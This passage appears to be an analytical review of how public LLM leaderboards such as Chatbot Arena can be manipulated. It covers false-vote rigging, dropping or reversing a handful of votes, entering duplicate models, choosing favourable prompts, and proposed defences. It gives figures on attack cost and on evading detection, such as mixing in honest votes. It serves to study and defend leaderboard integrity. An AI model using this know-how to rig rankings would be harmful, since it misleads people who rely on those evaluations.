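The site chooses the pairs and any one model rarely appears, so the attacker has to view far more comparisons than they vote on. Low-ranked models were easier to move, partly because they had fewer votes. The third-place model had 77,509 votes, and pushing it down one place took 3,125 false votes.

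An attacker can raise a target model further by voting on every comparison, not only those in which it appears. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested this on a similar set of 1.7 million votes covering 129 models. With 20,000 new comparisons, voting only when the target appeared raised it by about four places on average, while voting on every comparison raised it by about ten. When the target never appeared, voting on the other models still raised it by five or six places.

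The two studies' vote counts are not directly comparable, because Min and colleagues use "vote" for what Huang and colleagues call a comparison viewed. If the site picks pairs evenly, 20,000 comparisons among 129 models include the target only about 310 times. Min and colleagues' gain of four places therefore came from roughly as many votes for the target as Huang and colleagues needed to move a model from fifth to fourth. Several of Min and colleagues' tests started from around 92nd place, so their gains are weak evidence about the top of the list.

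Fleisig and colleagues tested attacks on a smaller dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. They allowed up to 10,000 false votes and compared two ways of choosing them. One recalculated the scores for each possible vote and chose the vote that helped the target model most. The other voted for the target if it appeared and for the weaker model if it didn't.

| | Recalculating each time | Simple rule |
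|---|---|---|
| Largest gain | 20 places | 15 places |
| Models that gained more than 10 places | 23 | 21 |
| Models that moved into the top five | 8 | 15 |

The simple rule got more models into the top five, so choosing the vote that helps most at each step isn't always the best plan over thousands of votes.

How far a model moves depends heavily on how many others have similar scores. Min and colleagues' 20,000 votes were only 1.2 percent of their data but moved models about ten places in a list of 129. In Fleisig and colleagues' data, the best predictor of a large gain from false votes was the number of models within 50 points above the target. On the leaderboard's scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57 percent of comparisons.

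The number of false votes needed for a given gain grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. When Fleisig and colleagues varied their dataset from a quarter to twice its original size, false votes equal to 10 percent of the data produced about the same gain at each size. But they made the larger versions by resampling the same votes, so the win rates stayed the same by design.

Arena reported more than five million votes in February 2026. If the same proportions hold, an attack on the scale of Fleisig and colleagues' would need about 500,000 false votes. Gains of two or three places, which took under 2 percent of their data, could need up to 100,000. But some of Arena's specialist leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to Fleisig and colleagues' dataset. New models are also less protected than the total number of votes suggests, because they can enter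 the leaderboard with as few as 1,000 votes.

All three studies simulated their attacks on stored votes instead of attacking a live site, and their main results assume that the attacker gets past the site's checks. On a live site, honest votes would keep arriving and dilute the false ones. Min and colleagues found that the attack still gained eight to ten places after they added 100,000 votes from other users, but those votes equal only about 6 percent of their data. An attacker who wanted to stay ahead for a year might have to keep voting.

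### Near-ties at the top

An attacker with access to the stored votes could have a much larger effect with far fewer changes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* found that removing 2 of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed which model ranked first. In those votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it rose from second to first.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) also tested reversing and adding votes. The table gives the fewest changes that replaced the leader in either study.

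| Data | Total results | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | About 29,850 | 28 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 12 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 15 |

These numbers are upper limits, because both studies search for influential votes approximately and can miss smaller sets. On WebDev Arena, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 179 removals where the earlier study needed 18. The first row also looks odd, since reversing a vote should affect the ranking at least as much as removing it. The two studies may have treated ties differently, or the search for reversals may have missed a smaller set.

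This fragility occurs wherever two leaders are almost tied, and the basketball figures show that it isn't limited to chatbots or careless voters. Swapping two nearly equal models does little harm to a reader who wants a good one. MT-bench, which uses 80 prepared questions and expert judges, was much more stable. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* suggests that its questions and judges may be the reason, but MT-bench also has only six models, which makes clear gaps between them more likely.

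On the Chatbot Arena data, Oyarhoseini and colleagues could also change the leader by adding nine votes. They could choose which models to compare, whereas a visitor has to accept the pair the site offers, so random pairing is a useful defence. On Vision Arena, they found no way to change the leader by adding up to 5 percent more votes. This probably reflects the limits of their search more than real resistance, because reversing 25 votes was enough to change the leader, and two added votes usually have about the same effect as one reversal.

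Taking uncertainty into account makes the results harder to change. If a lower-ranked model counts as having overtaken another only when their confidence intervals no longer overlap, an attacker needs about 13 times as many changes on average. As of March 2026, according to Hays and colleagues, Arena did not allow ties in its ranks, so a lead well within the margin of error still decided which model came first.

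### Adding models and choosing prompts

A company can also improve its position without false votes through *strategic nomination*, which means adding models that its own model beats more often than its rivals do. Suppose again that each pair is compared 100 times, with B beating A by 55 to 45, A beating C by 80 to 20 and B beating C by 75 to 25. B leads A by 130 wins to 125. Each added copy of C gives A 80 more wins and B 75 more, so one copy ties them and two put A first, even though B still beats A.

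Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of whichever existing model helped the target most. One model rose from 19th to 4th, but most gained between one and seven places. This attack used more data than the false-vote attack, which was limited to 10,000 votes. The average model in the dataset took part in about 3,600 comparisons, so ten copies would add about 36,000.

Removing models can also change the order of those that remain. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and all its votes from the Chatbot Arena data, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised to mark retired models explicitly, which makes such changes easier to trace but doesn't prevent them.

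A company can also gain by entering copies of its own model, because each copy gets its own random set of votes and the company can advertise whichever does best. If ten equally good models compete, each has a 10 percent chance of coming first. If one company enters its model ten times, its chance rises to 10 in 19, or 53 percent. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes per pair, another copy helps whenever a model has a realistic but uncertain chance of winning a leaderboard that its maker cares about.

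They also simulated this using Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true strengths. On some leaderboards, a single copy raised some models by seven places or more. The effect was largest where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average, as on the coding and expert leaderboards. It was much smaller on the main text leaderboard and almost disappeared for the very best models. In a live experiment that Hays and colleagues cite, researchers submitted identical copies of models to Arena, and one copy ranked several places above another.

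An attacker can also vote honestly but choose prompts that suit the target model. Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each model did best relative to the others, then added up to 10,000 comparisons in that language. Models rose by up to 15 places, and as few as 500 added comparisons were enough to move some of them.

Luck may explain part of this gain. The added comparisons were copies of existing ones, and a language needed only 20 comparisons to qualify. If a language had only 20, each would appear about 500 times, so a short run of good results could greatly raise a model's rank. Models whose best language had fewer comparisons did tend to gain more. But when Fleisig and colleagues grouped prompts by features such as creativity and mathematics rather than by language, the largest gain was still 14 places.

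The largest rise, 45 places, came from combining added models with chosen prompts. But only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places under this combined attack, compared with 23 under false voting alone.

### Checks on voters

Chatbot Arena had bot detection, rate limits and checks for malicious users before it worked with Huang and colleagues, who reported the weakness in August 2024. By the time they published, it was adding reCAPTCHA tests and logins. It said then that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking, though a successful attacker would have tried to avoid notice.

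Such measures mainly make an attack more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack would cost at most about $440 without defences. If a site limited each account to 100 comparisons, an attacker would need 450 accounts to make the 45,000 comparisons required to move a model from second to first. A well-funded attacker could still pay real people to vote.

Checking how people vote catches only some attackers. Huang and colleagues propose a statistical test that compares a user's choices with those of ordinary users. It identified attackers who voted at random in comparisons that didn't include the target model, but attackers who followed the public ranking in those comparisons could easily evade it. Publishing slightly altered scores would expose people whose votes follow them, but would also make the leaderboard less accurate for everyone.

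Min and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. When their attacker mixed in about 20 percent ordinary votes, the detection rate fell to 20 percent while the gain in rank shrank by less than 15 percent. They also tried discarding any vote that contradicted a result the existing scores rated at least 70 percent likely, but the attacker still gained six or seven places. This filter also discards honest upsets, so a model that wins 75 percent of its comparisons with another would appear to win all of them.

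No check on voters stops someone who votes honestly on carefully chosen prompts. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, but they haven't tested this on votes. The groups would have to be large. If 40 languages counted equally in a dataset of 100,000 votes, a language with 20 votes would carry the weight of 2,500, and an attacker could take it over with few votes. Fixing each language's weight at its usual share of traffic would avoid that problem.

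### Checks on added models

Arena's submission rules mostly address whether the tested model is the one the public gets. Arena (2026) requires companies to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the public version, and removes the model from the leaderboard if it differs. Two copies of the same model could both pass that test. LMArena also said in its response that all companies may test several variants before release, and argued that the advantage of picking a lucky variant fades quickly as new votes arrive. Hays and colleagues agree that private testing gives no such advantage if the public score uses only fresh votes, but copies that stay on the public leaderboard still get separate chances at a lucky score.

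Under their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, each company ranks its own models, and no model can score higher than any that its maker ranked above it. Suppose a company submits two copies of a model and ranks the first above the second. If the first scores 1,300 and the second 1,310, the second drops to 1,300. The company's best score is always that of the copy it ranked first, so the second copy no longer gives it an extra chance at a high score.

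In simulations, the method removed nearly all the benefit of copying, and it made the overall ranking more accurate unless companies ranked their own models very inaccurately. A company could still get around it by submitting copies one at a time and ranking each new one above the last until one did well. The method also doesn't address false votes.

Fleisig and colleagues instead propose *harmonic weighting*, which gives more weight to wins by strong models. They rank the models by their head-to-head results and multiply the wins of the model in place $r$ by

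$$w=(1-\beta)+\frac{\beta}{r}.$$

At $\beta=0$ this is ordinary Bradley–Terry. At $\beta=0.75$, a win by the first model counts fully and a win by the 55th counts about a quarter as much. The idea comes from a variant of Borda used in Nauru, where strategic voting and nomination seem to work less well than under ordinary Borda in Kiribati. The table shows how much each model could gain from added copies, and how many of the 1,485 pairs of models the weighting reorders without an attack.

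| $\beta$ | Largest gain | Average gain | Pairs reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 0 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | About 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 | About 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | About 40 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | About 110 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a weighting value of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. A value of 0.5 seems at least as good, since it lowers both gains and changes the honest order half as much. They tested the weighting only against added models, so its effect on false votes is unknown.
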